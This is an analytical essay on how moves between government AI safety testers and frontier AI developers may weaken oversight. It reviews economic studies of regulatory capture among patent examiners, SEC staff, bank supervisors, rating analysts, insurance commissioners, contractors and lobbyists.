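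The September ruling could discourage precaution. A developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests does the kind of thing the judges called manipulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that the government could now designate any contractor whose restrictions it dislikes, even if those restrictions are lawful and applied in good faith. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* concludes that the law may now apply to domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. A company that sells to the Pentagon might therefore leave out a safeguard it would otherwise include.

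### What a former official can offer a developer

In the worked example, the developer gained most from knowing the institute's minimum, but this knowledge goes out of date. The officials on the Revolving Door Project's list served under President Biden, whose executive order required companies to share safety test results. Trump scrapped that requirement. An official who helped enforce Biden's order knows little about how many days of testing Trump's officials would accept, while someone who left the American testing centre last month may know the exact number.

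Other knowledge lasts longer because testers often reuse methods, career staff stay when presidents change, and the rules for classified work change slowly. A former tester may know which dangerous abilities the government cannot yet measure, and those gaps could last for years. A Biden official's contacts may also become valuable again under a future Democratic president.

Access also depends on politics, because a former official can provide it only if serving officials want to talk to them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that Dean Ball joined a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon in March 2026, about three months before his move to OpenAI became public. Groups of former national security officials, service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed briefs on Anthropic's side. The government can reply to a court brief because it is public, but a private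 call to a former colleague is harder to answer because the government's negotiators may not know about it.

Developers account for only part of the government's loss of expertise. Pirate Wires, an online publication, looked up 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy and found that most of the top AI staff had gone to universities and think tanks, and only some to the industry. The government lost their daily work wherever they went, though a professor can more easily advise it later than a developer's employee can.

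Recruitment seems to be a bigger problem than departures. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that fewer than 1% of people with doctorates in AI go into government. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the American testing centre needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan, more than five times its current budget. Stopping every move to a developer would not close that funding gap, but the gap makes each departure more disruptive because a small team has fewer people who can take over.

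### What the government gets in return

Former officials may bring public concerns into a company. Someone who has watched a safety institute struggle with late or incomplete access can explain why the testers need eight weeks, and may argue for giving them that time. In the worked example, this would raise the developer's limit without any threat from the government. Paul Christiano could make this kind of case from his seat on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI.

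But a former official who argues for delaying a release has to persuade people whose company would lose money from the delay. The developer also chooses whom to hire and what job to give them. A former official in charge of government relations has less chance to delay a release than one on a safety committee, so the benefit depends more on the person's role than on the number of hires.

Hiring from industry could help the government. Suppose the institute hires a former employee of the developer and learns that the company would accept 12 weeks. If the institute can make a final offer, it can ask for all 12 instead of getting 8. That gain of four weeks equals the loss when the developer learns the institute's minimum and the period falls from 8 weeks to 4. A former employee could also tell the institute which internal tests the company has run but not shared.

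The American government gave up this advantage when it removed Collin Burns, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, from its testing centre. People who leave developers can still inform the public debate. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team and now works with a research group at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the focus on existential risk distracts from present dangers such as the military use of AI. Officials can read her work or consult her, but they can't rely on her experience in a negotiation as they could if she worked for them.

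The premise that the government gets nothing of equal value in return is therefore not true of job moves in general, but it is plausible for the United States in 2026, given the number of officials that developers hired and the way the government treated Burns.

### Three effects that people often run together

Critics who argue that the revolving door weakens the government may mean a loss of staff, a transfer of information or a change in officials' incentives. A single job move can cause all three, but they happen at different times and benefit different companies.

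The effect of losing staff starts when an official leaves and extends to every developer that the institute tests. It is much the same whether the official joins OpenAI, moves to a university or retires. A researcher could detect it by comparing how many models the institute tested, how long the tests took and how many serious flaws they found before and after several departures. If the work suffered just as much when people left for universities, the cause would be the loss of staff and not the new employer. The effect should fade once the institute trains replacements.

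If a former official tells a new employer about the government's tests or negotiating limits, the information helps mainly that company. After the hire, the company's offers might move close to the minimum the government would accept, while its rivals' offers stay the same. Or its models might improve on the government's existing tests but not on new tests of the same ability. The advantage should disappear when the government changes its tests or limits. A researcher would need to rule out the possibility that the former official made the company's models safer, in which case they should do better on the new tests too.

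The prospect of a job in industry affects officials while they are still in government, including some who never leave. An official who hopes for a job at a developer might ask for less testing or leave an awkward finding out of a report. This could be a quid pro quo, in which the official gives favourable treatment in exchange for a later job under an explicit or unspoken agreement.

De Chiara and Schwarz explain how such an understanding could arise without anyone discussing it. In their model, a company wants approval for a product that brings it a benefit $G$. With probability $q$ the product is unsafe and does damage $D$, where

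$$D > G > qD$$

For example, $G$ might be 10, $D$ might be 50 and $q$ might be 10%. The average damage is then 5, so a government with no evidence of danger approves the product. If an official finds that the product is unsafe but hides the evidence, the company gains 10 and other people suffer damage of 50.

The company can't sign a contract that rewards an official for leniency, so the official has to trust that the job will come. Each time the company hires a lenient official, other officials can see that it rewards leniency, while the company can say that it hired the person for their skills. A bribe couldn't reassure other officials in this way because it would have to stay secret. Hiring works as a reward only if the company deals with the agency repeatedly and cares enough about future decisions to keep its reputation for rewarding leniency.

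Frontier developers fit those two conditions fairly well, since they return to the same safety institutes with each new AI system. The rest of the model fits less well because it assumes that one official can conceal the evidence, whereas teams usually test frontier systems and several people would know about a serious finding. The model also assumes that the government approves products unless someone reports a danger, so an official can help the company by staying silent. If the developer had to show that its system was safe, a lenient official would have to accept poor evidence openly, which colleagues could more easily notice.

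The prospect of a job might also make officials stricter, to show that they are good at finding flaws. To tell which effect is stronger, a researcher would look at decisions officials made while still in government. If officials were more lenient only towards companies that were hiring, and became less so when those companies stopped, that would suggest the prospect of a job had influenced them. If they became more lenient towards every developer at once, a new policy from above would be a better explanation.

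| | Loss of staff | Transfer of information | Changed incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it starts | When the official leaves | After the official joins the developer | While the official is still in government |
| Who benefits | Any developer that wants less scrutiny | Mainly the new employer | Companies that officials hope to join |
| What would reveal it | Less or slower testing, even when staff leave for universities | Better terms for one company, or better results only on tests the official knew | Milder decisions towards companies that are hiring |
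| What would make it fade | Trained replacements | New tests and new negotiating limits | An end to hiring, or no hope of a job |

Outsiders can't make these comparisons for the American testing centre as long as it isn't allowed to publish its assessments. They would also need to know how many weeks officials asked for, how many they got, and who negotiated. Patent offices and financial regulators keep better records of what individual officials decided, and economists have used those records to study whether officials favour the companies they later join.

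## Do serving officials go easier on possible future employers?

If officials trade leniency for jobs (a quid pro quo), these records should show that they treated the companies they later joined more leniently than other companies.

The competence account predicts that serving officials will be strict with possible future employers. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traces this account to two economics papers from 1995. In Che's model, officials can spend their time mastering the subject or building connections inside the agency. If companies hire former officials for their knowledge, serving officials have a reason to learn the rules thoroughly and enforce them hard. Salant suggests that officials may also enforce the rules strictly to show employers their ability. But if companies mainly want someone who can influence the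 agency, deHaan and colleagues expect officials to neglect enforcement or soften it.

Zheng's *The revolving door* adds a third account, market expansion. Former officials often earn their living by helping companies deal with regulation, so serving officials may want more of it. They might bring more cases, extend the agency's powers, or prefer complex rules and flexible standards that companies need an expert to interpret. Zheng offers this as a possibility for others to test and does not claim it is the main motive in every agency.

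| | Quid pro quo | Competence | Market expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of likely employers | Milder than for other companies | As strict as for others, or stricter | More cases and higher penalties across the industry |
| When companies hire more | Leniency grows | Effort and accuracy grow | Regulation grows |
| Rules that officials write | Lighter | No clear prediction | More complex or more flexible |

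All three accounts assume that officials think about later jobs while still in government, and there is good evidence that many do. American federal employees face restrictions on their next job once their base salary passes a threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found that salaries cluster just below the threshold, particularly in agencies with broad regulatory powers. Some officials apparently give up pay to avoid the restrictions. This shows that they value a future job in industry, but it doesn't show what they do to get one.

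### Patent examiners

The most detailed evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. The working paper *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann 2018, revised July 2024) examines just over a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015.

A patent examiner decides how much of an invention a patent will protect. Law firms handle most applications, and many hire former examiners, who can earn much more there. An examiner with two years' experience typically made about $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a new patent attorney could make as much as $160,000. The examiner and the law firm see each other's names on their correspondence. A supervisor reviews each decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a "rubber stamp", so one examiner controls a result that a possible employer cares about.

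The office sends each application to a specialised unit, which assigns it to one of its examiners almost at random. This matters for the study because examiners who could choose their own work might pick a favourite firm's strongest applications and grant them all. They would then look lenient without having lowered their standards.

Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms. If an examiner normally grants 60 of every 100 applications, this would mean granting about 68 to 71 of every 100 from a future employer. The estimates vary with the statistical controls used. The lowest accounts for how generous each examiner is and how successful each firm is in general. It is equivalent to 8.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the effect is clearly above zero but its size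 is uncertain.

The extra patents also seem to be worse. Later patents cite the earlier ones they build on, so economists often use citations as a rough measure of quality. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations, as one would expect if the examiners had let weaker applications through.

Examiners also narrowed these patents less. An examiner usually makes a firm add qualifying words to its broadest claim, which reduces what the patent covers. The average addition was about 65 words, but firms that later hired the examiner had to add roughly 12 to 14 fewer. The claims data contain errors that Tabakovic and Wollmann could not correct, so they give this result less weight.

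### Was it really about jobs?

Examiners probably don't favour future employers simply because they like the technology those firms specialise in. Such a preference could lead an examiner to grant a firm more patents and later join it, without the hope of a job affecting the decisions. But examiners work in narrow units. One unit handles only the mechanical parts of disk drives, so its examiners have little opportunity to favour one technology over another.

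The firm may instead have hired the examiner because of the favourable decisions, and this is harder to rule out. The accounting researcher Ben Lourie found a similar pattern among stock analysts, who gave better recommendations to companies they were about to join. He told the University of Chicago's Booth business school that a company has little reason to hire an analyst who thinks badly of it. If that explains the pattern, the analysts already held their good opinions and were not trying to win a job.

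Tabakovic and Wollmann answered this objection by looking at firms that might have hired an examiner but did not. Surveys suggest that people choosing between similar jobs care most about location, so an examiner who later took a job in one part of Chicago had probably considered other firms nearby. Examiners granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in their later employer's ZIP code. In the example, that is about 64 to 67 grants instead of 60. These firms did not hire the examiners, so they can't have picked them for their leniency.

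Examiners also favoured future employers more in years of strong job growth, by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 7.4 points in years of weak growth. Law firms hired three times as many examiners in 2005, when the economy was growing well, as in 2009, during the recession. An examiner's personal taste for a firm should not change with the economy, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

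Another test used where examiners went to college, which was settled before they joined the patent office. People tend to take jobs near their colleges. Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their colleges, while examiners who stayed at the office did not.

A more innocent explanation for this kind of result could be that people who leave a place remember the good things about it. Kimberly Cornaggia, who studies credit ratings, suggested this to Chicago Booth. She, Jess Cornaggia and a colleague found that analysts who had moved away from their home state rated its bonds more generously than other analysts did, while those who still lived there were harsher. But most patent examiners work in Virginia, and many of those who stay at the office must also have gone to college elsewhere. If fond memories explained the result, these examiners should have favoured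 firms near their old colleges too.

Together, these tests make a strong case that the prospect of a job affected some examiners' decisions, but they do not show that anyone made a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann write in *Revolving doors and regulatory capture*, a column about the study, that explicit agreements are probably very rare. Examiners can be influenced without one if they avoid annoying a firm where they may soon apply for a job.

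### Why the study does not recommend job bans

The examiners who later left for law firms granted patents that received about 6% to 9% more citations overall than those their colleagues granted. They seem to have made better decisions than other examiners, except where a future or possible employer was involved.

This is one reason Tabakovic and Wollmann do not conclude that the government should restrict examiners' later jobs. A ban might stop good people from joining the patent office. The prospect of a better job may also make examiners work harder, and the study cannot measure whether the benefit of that extra effort outweighs the harm from favouritism. It compares how the same examiner treated different firms, so it does not show how the whole office would perform if nobody could leave for a law firm.

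They add that leniency may be neither the main reason firms hire particular examiners nor the patent office's most serious problem. They chose the office because it keeps unusually good data. In their column they also consider hiding examiners' names from firms, but they expect this to fail in most agencies because officials and companies have to talk so often.

### Lawyers at the securities regulator

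The best evidence for the competence account comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law. deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms, many of which defend companies against the SEC.

The researchers measured toughness by how much money the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive. Lawyers who left for private firms won larger sums than their colleagues in cases that involved money, but were no different on the other two measures.

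The difference was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers who joined firms in the middle of the range for this specialism with lawyers who joined firms more specialised than three-quarters of the rest. The second group had won 28% more in damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to lead to criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to name the chief executive. An SEC lawyer's experience is most useful to the more specialised firms, and a quid pro quo would presumably be most tempting there.

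Toughness may have helped these lawyers get jobs, or the best lawyers may have been both tougher and more employable. deHaan and colleagues tried to account for ability using information such as whether a lawyer had gone to an Ivy League law school. That is a crude measure, but which explanation is right matters little to the public, which got tougher enforcement either way.

There were exceptions among lawyers who later joined specialised firms. Those based in Washington were more lenient on some measures, as were those whose new firms already employed many former SEC staff. Lawyers in Washington had more access to the agency's senior officials, so their new employers may have wanted connections more than legal skill, which is when deHaan and colleagues expected leniency.

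The study's main weakness is that it covers only cases the SEC had already decided to bring. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could recommend dropping an investigation, which would leave no court record. deHaan and colleagues tested for this indirectly by looking at cases with heavy press coverage. Lawyers would find these cases hard to drop, so they would have to do any favour through the choice of charges. They found no sign of this, but the test provides little evidence about cases with less coverage, where a favour would be easiest.

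Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight accepted the study's findings but told The New York Times (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*) that his group had found former SEC employees in contact with current ones long before any litigation. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) considered the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

### Bank supervisors

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. It compares how many people moved between regulators and the private sector with how many severe penalties regulators imposed in each state and year.

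If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, we would expect fewer supervisors to leave for the private sector when enforcement is heavy. Lucca and colleagues found that more of them left during those periods. They suggest an explanation they call "regulatory schooling", in which supervisors learn complicated new rules at the agency and then sell that knowledge to banks. This explanation is close to Zheng's theory because it gives supervisors a reason to favor complicated rules.

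But the study does not link individual supervisors' decisions to their later employers. When regulators impose more penalties, banks need more people who understand the rules, and they might hire lenient supervisors as readily as strict ones. In its account of the study, Chicago Booth says that the supervisors who left were themselves more likely to be tough, but the data do not show this. Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve" and accept that it could miss favouritism towards particular banks.

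### Credit-rating analysts

Credit-rating analysts work for private companies, but they do a similar job to regulators when they judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that analysts gave inflated ratings to companies they later worked for. The average increase was 0.18 to 0.23 of a grade, according to Chicago Booth. That is equivalent to rating about one company in five a full grade too high.

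The economist Elisabeth Kempf studied analysts who left for investment banks and found that their ratings were more accurate than their colleagues'. They were less accurate about the banks that later hired them, though she had few such cases. Accuracy also seemed to improve when investment banks were hiring more. Kempf thinks these job moves may do more good than harm.

Her results resemble those for patent examiners. In both groups, the people who left did better work in general but worse work when a future employer was involved. The quid pro quo and competence accounts can therefore both be true of the same person. An analyst, for example, can build a reputation for accuracy and still be generous in the few ratings that affect their next job.

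### Insurance commissioners

Each US state has a commissioner who checks that insurers can pay their customers' claims. *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) followed the careers of 271 commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018. About 37% of them went on to work in the industry.

A commissioner's main tool is the financial examination. The insurer pays for this audit, which lasts eight months on average. Each insurer should have one at least every five years, but the commissioner can order one earlier and decides what happens afterwards. Commissioners who later joined the industry conducted 9% fewer examinations per year in office. They were 13.6% less likely to order one early, and they responded less when an insurer's financial cushion shrank.

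These commissioners' examinations were also 7% less likely to make an insurer correct its financial statements. This suggests that skill doesn't explain why they did fewer examinations, since commissioners who knew which insurers to worry about would presumably find more problems per examination. The gap was larger for big insurers, which are the most likely employers. The commissioners also did not make up for it with other penalties, most of which they used less.

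Shortly before leaving office, the commissioners who later worked in the industry began to examine insurers more often, although the results were still mild. Tenekedjieva suggests that they used these examinations to introduce themselves to possible employers. Counting only the examinations in a commissioner's last year would therefore make this group look stricter than the other commissioners.

Commissioners who like the industry might be both more lenient and more willing to work in it, even if they never think about a job while in office. To separate this explanation from the effect of job prospects, Tenekedjieva looked at states that tightened their rules on commissioners' later employment. Commissioners who later joined the industry became stricter after the rules changed, which suggests that the prospect of a job had influenced them.

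Older studies found effects that were weaker or appeared later in an official's term. According to the Revolving Door Project, Grace and Phillips reported in 2007 that commissioners who moved to the insurance industry were only "mildly lenient" about prices. The same study found a larger effect among commissioners who wanted higher political office, so an official can have reasons to please an industry without wanting to work in it. Lucca and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Cohen, which found that American broadcasting and telecommunications commissioners who later joined the industry voted more in its favour during their final year in office.

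### Heads of federal agencies

Most of these studies concern staff or state officials, but the best-known job moves involve people at the top. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) summarises research on about 500 people who led 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. It counts someone as a revolving-door regulator if they worked in the private sector for more than six months both before and after leading the agency.

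Agencies under these leaders were stricter. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024), an earlier draft, reports that they took 53% more enforcement actions a year, and that the total value of those actions was nearly six times as high. These leaders were also 45% to 60% more likely to oversee rules of above-average complexity, based on three measures that include length and the number of words such as "must" and "shall".

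Duchin and Wang conclude that the results fit both the competence account and "bureaucratic capital", meaning knowledge and connections that are worth more when regulation is complicated. Zheng would also predict the greater complexity. It is hard to explain as a simple display of skill, since a capable official could also write a short rule.

The study is weaker evidence about favours to particular companies. Its definition covers any private-sector job, so the head of an environmental agency who came from a university-owned company and left for a bank could qualify without having regulated either employer. Agency totals also reflect the work of thousands of staff, and a new leader may announce penalties in cases that a predecessor began. The sample size is unclear because the draft gives it as roughly 500 people in one place and 1,338 in another.

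Other research on whole agencies suggests that officials go easier on possible future employers. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that removing all federal restrictions on later jobs would make regulators almost 3% more lenient, according to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*. Duchin and Wang describe a 2022 study in which SEC lawyers brought more enforcement actions after they came under stricter limits on their next job.

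### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the researchers could observe | Could they identify the later employer's cases? | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann, patent examiners | Each decision, including refusals | Yes | Leniency towards future and possible employers |
| Cornaggia and colleagues, rating analysts | Each rating | Yes | Inflated ratings for future employers |
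| Tenekedjieva, insurance commissioners | Examinations, their results and how rarely they took place | No, but large insurers stood in for likely employers | Leniency, especially towards large insurers |
| deHaan and colleagues, SEC lawyers | Cases after the SEC had sued | Only partly, because the employers were law firms | Mostly tougher enforcement |
| Lucca and colleagues, bank supervisors | Totals by state and year | No | More departures when enforcement was heavy |
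| Duchin and Wang, agency heads | Totals by agency and year | No | More enforcement and more complex rules |

An official's total number of penalties can hide favouritism towards possible employers. Suppose that an official handles 100 cases a year, five of which involve companies she would like to join. Her colleagues impose a penalty in 40% of cases, whoever the company is, so a typical colleague would penalise two of those five companies and 38 of the other 95. The official wants to look capable, so she penalises 43 of the 95, but she penalises only one of the five possible employers. Her total is 44, against 40 for a typical colleague. A study of totals would correctly find that she is stricter than her colleagues overall, but it would miss that she is half as strict with the companies she might join.

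Some leniency is also missing from public data. The patent data include applications that failed, and Tenekedjieva could count examinations that never happened because she knew how many insurers each state had to supervise. But the SEC does not publish the names of companies it investigated and did not charge. If the official in the example dropped her investigations of all five possible employers before anyone filed charges, a study of court cases would include only the 95 where she was tough. This might explain part of the SEC result, though nobody has shown that it does.

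Employers also differ in whether they benefit from lenient officials. A patent firm's clients pay it to obtain patents, so it benefits directly from a generous examiner. A firm that defends companies against the SEC gets more business when the SEC is aggressive, and it needs lawyers who can win hard cases. Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that it may also hire the toughest prosecutors to avoid facing them again. Being strict may therefore make an SEC lawyer more attractive to future employers.

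Tenekedjieva prefers another explanation. States regulate insurance, while the federal government regulates most of the rest of finance, and other research has found state regulators more lenient. This may explain some of the difference between her results and those for the SEC, but it cannot explain why examiners at the patent office, a federal agency, were lenient.

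## What changes after a company hires a former official

An official who was strict in office can still use her knowledge of the agency or her contacts there to help a company that hires her. Researchers have found signs of such help in government contracts and lobbyists' incomes, but when they looked in the wording of federal rules, they found none.

### Government contracts

Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, traced the careers of 420,153 people who held top jobs at 12,869 American companies between 2000 and 2018. They identified those who had worked at any of 187 federal agencies and compared their careers with the contracts the agencies signed. In an average year, about half the companies had a former official in a top job, and about 18% had one who had joined within two years of leaving an agency. Among these recent leavers, the median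 gap between the two jobs was about five weeks.

On average, a company had a 2.75% chance of winning a contract from a given agency in a given year. After it appointed someone who had recently left that agency, the chance rose by 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points, almost doubling. The increase lasted for at least three years. Emery and Faccio found no increase when the new executive had left the agency more than two years earlier, which suggests that the benefit comes from up-to-date knowledge or contacts.

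A growing company might hire more former officials and also win more contracts. Emery and Faccio controlled for changes that affected the whole company, or the agency's dealings with the whole industry, but they could not control for changes that involved only that company and that agency. For example, a software company that decided to start selling to the Navy might hire a former Navy official as part of the plan, and would have won some contracts without her. Emery and Faccio accept that companies tend to hire from an agency when they expect to do more business with it, and they call their findings descriptive.

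#### What the timing shows

If a company hires an official to reward a favour, the favour should come before the job. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official, went to prison for inflating the price of a deal to lease aircraft from Boeing, her future employer. A company that hires an official for her knowledge or contacts should benefit after she arrives. Most of the evidence shows companies benefiting after the hire. An official might arrange a contract that her agency signs only after she leaves, but this is unlikely to explain contracts signed three or more years later.

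However, companies were also 75% more likely to win a contract in the year before the appointment, as would be expected if officials awarded contracts in return for jobs. Emery and Faccio point out that a company may instead hire an official to help carry out a contract it has just won. When they compared these companies with similar ones that had not hired anyone who had recently left government, the increase before the appointment became smaller and was no longer statistically significant, while the increase after it remained.

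Emery and Faccio also looked at presidential appointees who changed jobs in the year after an election. These appointees can do a company a favour, and often know they will soon need work. They found no increase in contracts before these moves, but the key estimate has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, so they could have missed an effect several times as large as the 2-point increase in the full sample.

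The timing is therefore good evidence that quid pro quo is not the usual reason for these appointments. It doesn't rule out favours in individual cases, or favours unrelated to contracts, such as a lenient inspection.

#### What happened to the price

The study's results on price bear more directly on bargaining. After signing a contract, a company can ask the agency for more money. Companies with a recently departed official in a top job obtained an increase on 2.10% of their contracts, compared with 0.86% for other companies. Their increases were also larger, averaging 238% of the original price versus 188%.

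Emery and Faccio used these figures to estimate the cost to the government:

$$2.10\% \times 238\% - 0.86\% \times 188\% \approx 3.38\%$$

Companies employing officials who had recently left government signed contracts worth $813 billion over the period. An extra 3.38% comes to $27.5 billion, which Emery and Faccio round to "nearly $30 billion". This is a rough estimate, because it applies the percentage for an average contract to the total value of all contracts, and large contracts in their data had much smaller percentage increases. Some of the money may also have paid for extra work that the agency wanted.

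The increases appeared mainly in fixed-price contracts, which agencies tend to use for simpler work. If companies were hiring former officials because their projects were difficult and the costs hard to predict, the increases would have appeared mainly in complex contracts, where the government usually agrees to cover the company's costs. In a shorter account of the study, Emery and Faccio suggest that a company may bid low to win a contract and then use a former official's knowledge of the agency to negotiate a higher price.

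Former officials can also make a company more careful. Emery and Faccio describe a 2017 study by Shive and Forster, who found that financial companies took less risk after appointing a former financial regulator, partly because they put more effort into managing risk. A former government tester on an AI developer's safety committee could have a similar effect.

### Lobbyists and their connections

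A lobbyist who used to work for a senator knows both the senator and how the Senate works. When the senator leaves office, the lobbyist's knowledge stays the same but the connection loses much of its value. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) used these departures to estimate what the connection was worth, and found that the lobbyists' revenue fell by an average of 24%.

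Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that the fall was immediate and long-lasting, and larger when the senator had held more powerful committee posts. Clients might already have been leaving if they knew that a senator was about to retire. But an early draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), reports a sharp fall even in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly.

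Clients may have paid some of the other 76% for connections too, since a former Senate employee may know several senators and many of their staff. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) tried to separate expertise from connections by looking at what lobbyists worked on. A lobbyist who mainly sells expertise should stick to one subject. But they found that when politicians moved to new committees, the lobbyists connected to them followed. For example, a lobbyist might switch from farming to banking because a friendly senator had done so.

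They also found a group of experts whom even politicians of the opposing party listened to, so expertise matters as well. Lobbyists earned a more consistent premium for connections, however, according to the abstract of *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*

Neither result shows that clients got the laws they wanted, since a company may pay well for a meeting that changes nobody's mind. The findings do suggest that the value of hiring someone for their connections depends on who later holds power. Some of the frontier developers' lobbyists probably became more valuable, and others less, when Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026.

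### Influence on agency rules

In *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, Dwidar and Thomas expected interest groups that employed former officials to have more success in changing federal rules. They collected 1,849 comments that 50 groups submitted on 1,674 proposed rules between 2000 and 2016, and used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of each comment's wording appeared in the final rule. They adjusted for the wording that comments often quote from the proposed rule, some of which survives in the final version.

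Of the 749 lobbyists who worked for these groups, 418 had held a federal job. Dwidar and Thomas found that groups that relied more on such lobbyists did not get more of their wording into the rules. The result was the same when they looked only at lobbyists who had worked for federal agencies. Longer comments had more influence, perhaps because they contained more detailed evidence.

This null result counts against the idea that any former official gives a group special influence. It is weaker evidence about people who know the agency from inside, because only 49 of the 749 lobbyists had worked for a federal agency, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Counting shared phrases can also miss important changes. The executive order on model review went from 90 days of access to 30, and software that looks for phrases of at least six words would barely register this change.

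Former officials may also influence rules earlier, before an agency publishes a proposal. Agencies often talk privately with selected groups at that stage. Dwidar and Thomas cite research by Yackee, who found that rules change more then than after public comment. A lobbyist who got a requirement removed from the first draft would have no reason to comment on it later. Dwidar and Thomas suggest that early influence could explain their result.

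Dwidar and Thomas describe contrasting research by Baumgartner and colleagues, who found that employing a former official was among the most consistent signs of lobbying success. Dwidar and Thomas suggest that former officials may matter more for influencing legislation than for changing an agency's rules.

Eckstein, Granov and Shillo argue in *Leave the Door Open?* that the effects of job moves depend on the agency a person leaves and the job they take. They examined the careers of 6,430 directors and executives at the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Of these, 495 had worked in government, and 298 of the 500 companies had at least one former official. The armed forces and the Federal Reserve supplied the most, while few or none came from the Environmental Protection Agency or the Federal Trade Commission.

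These data show who moves and where they go, but not what changes afterwards. For that, Eckstein and colleagues rely on others' research, including the patent-examiner study. Their data still give reason for caution about counts of former officials. Only 128 of the 495 had gone to work in the sector they had dealt with in government, according to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Just over a third had joined their companies within two years of leaving office. If Emery and Faccio are right that only recent experience helps a company win contracts, most of the 495 would have been little help in winning business from their old agencies.

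### Officials who come from industry

Officials who used to work for a company may go easy on it even if they don't want another job there. The SEC, the American securities regulator, reviews the accounts that public companies file. Many of the accountants who do this came from the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit most of those companies. An SEC accountant may therefore have to review accounts that her former firm approved.

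Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, collected the work histories of more than 250 SEC accountants and the results of more than 19,000 reviews. To find errors that the SEC should have caught, they looked at accounts that companies later had to correct. Review teams that included someone from the auditor's firm were about 30% less likely to catch these errors.

The gap is larger in the version accepted by *The Accounting Review*. Teams with a connected reviewer caught 16% to 19% of errors, depending on team size, while other teams caught 32%, according to McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*.

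Connected reviewers made fewer comments on the accounts and challenged companies' answers less. Kubic and colleagues found that these reviewers were less likely to ask about the part of the accounts that later turned out to be wrong, and less likely to get the company to correct it when they did ask.

Toynbee suspects that the reviewers did this unconsciously. The effect was strongest in their first three to five years at the SEC and weaker among people who had worked elsewhere between the accounting firm and the SEC. In McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, the researchers attribute this pattern to officials gradually losing their old professional identity and adopting the norms of their new workplace.

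Some reviewers may also have hoped to return to their old firm. The McCombs School of Business mentions Treasury staff who helped write tax rules that benefited their former clients and later returned to their accounting firms with promotions and higher pay. Leniency that fades over the years fits loyalty to a former employer better than hope of returning, but it doesn't rule out the latter.

The study does not show that the SEC should stop hiring from accounting firms, because it examined who reviews whose work, not how well an agency would do without people from industry. About three-quarters of the reviewers had worked for one of the Big Four, so the more successful teams probably also included many former Big Four employees, though not from the firm that had audited the accounts. Toynbee says such people have practical knowledge and can concentrate on the riskiest areas.

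Research on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, is less clear. In 1979 Gormley found that commissioners who had worked in broadcasting were more likely to side with the industry. Cohen extended this work in 1986, but later researchers describe his findings differently. Emery and Faccio report that he found a commissioner's industry background unimportant, while Dwidar and Thomas cite him as further evidence that it matters.

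People who hold government and company roles at the same time may be a greater risk than former officials. Emery and Faccio cite a 2022 study by Heese that found signs of lenient treatment for German companies with a serving regulator on their boards. Paul Christiano is in a somewhat similar position because he has roles at both the OpenAI Foundation and the American testing centre, although he has agreed to stay out of the centre's evaluations.

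### How far the results carry over to frontier AI

None of these studies measures what happens when someone moves between a safety institute and a frontier developer. Emery and Faccio's data end in 2018, before any safety institute existed.

Emery and Faccio's results probably apply best to developers' sales to government. Several former officials at OpenAI and Anthropic work on supplying models to agencies, and a company that hires such people probably expects to do more business with their former colleagues. Emery and Faccio also found that companies appointed 10% to 29% more former officials after an agency substantially increased its rules for their industry. New AI laws took effect while frontier developers were hiring, so an increase in hiring isn't by itself evidence that anyone was returning a favour.

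It is harder to apply the studies to safety testing, which differs from most of the settings in several ways.

| | Settings in the studies | Safety testing of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | Often thousands | A handful |
| Supply of experts | Large professions, such as accounting and law | Very few people, whom developers also want to hire |
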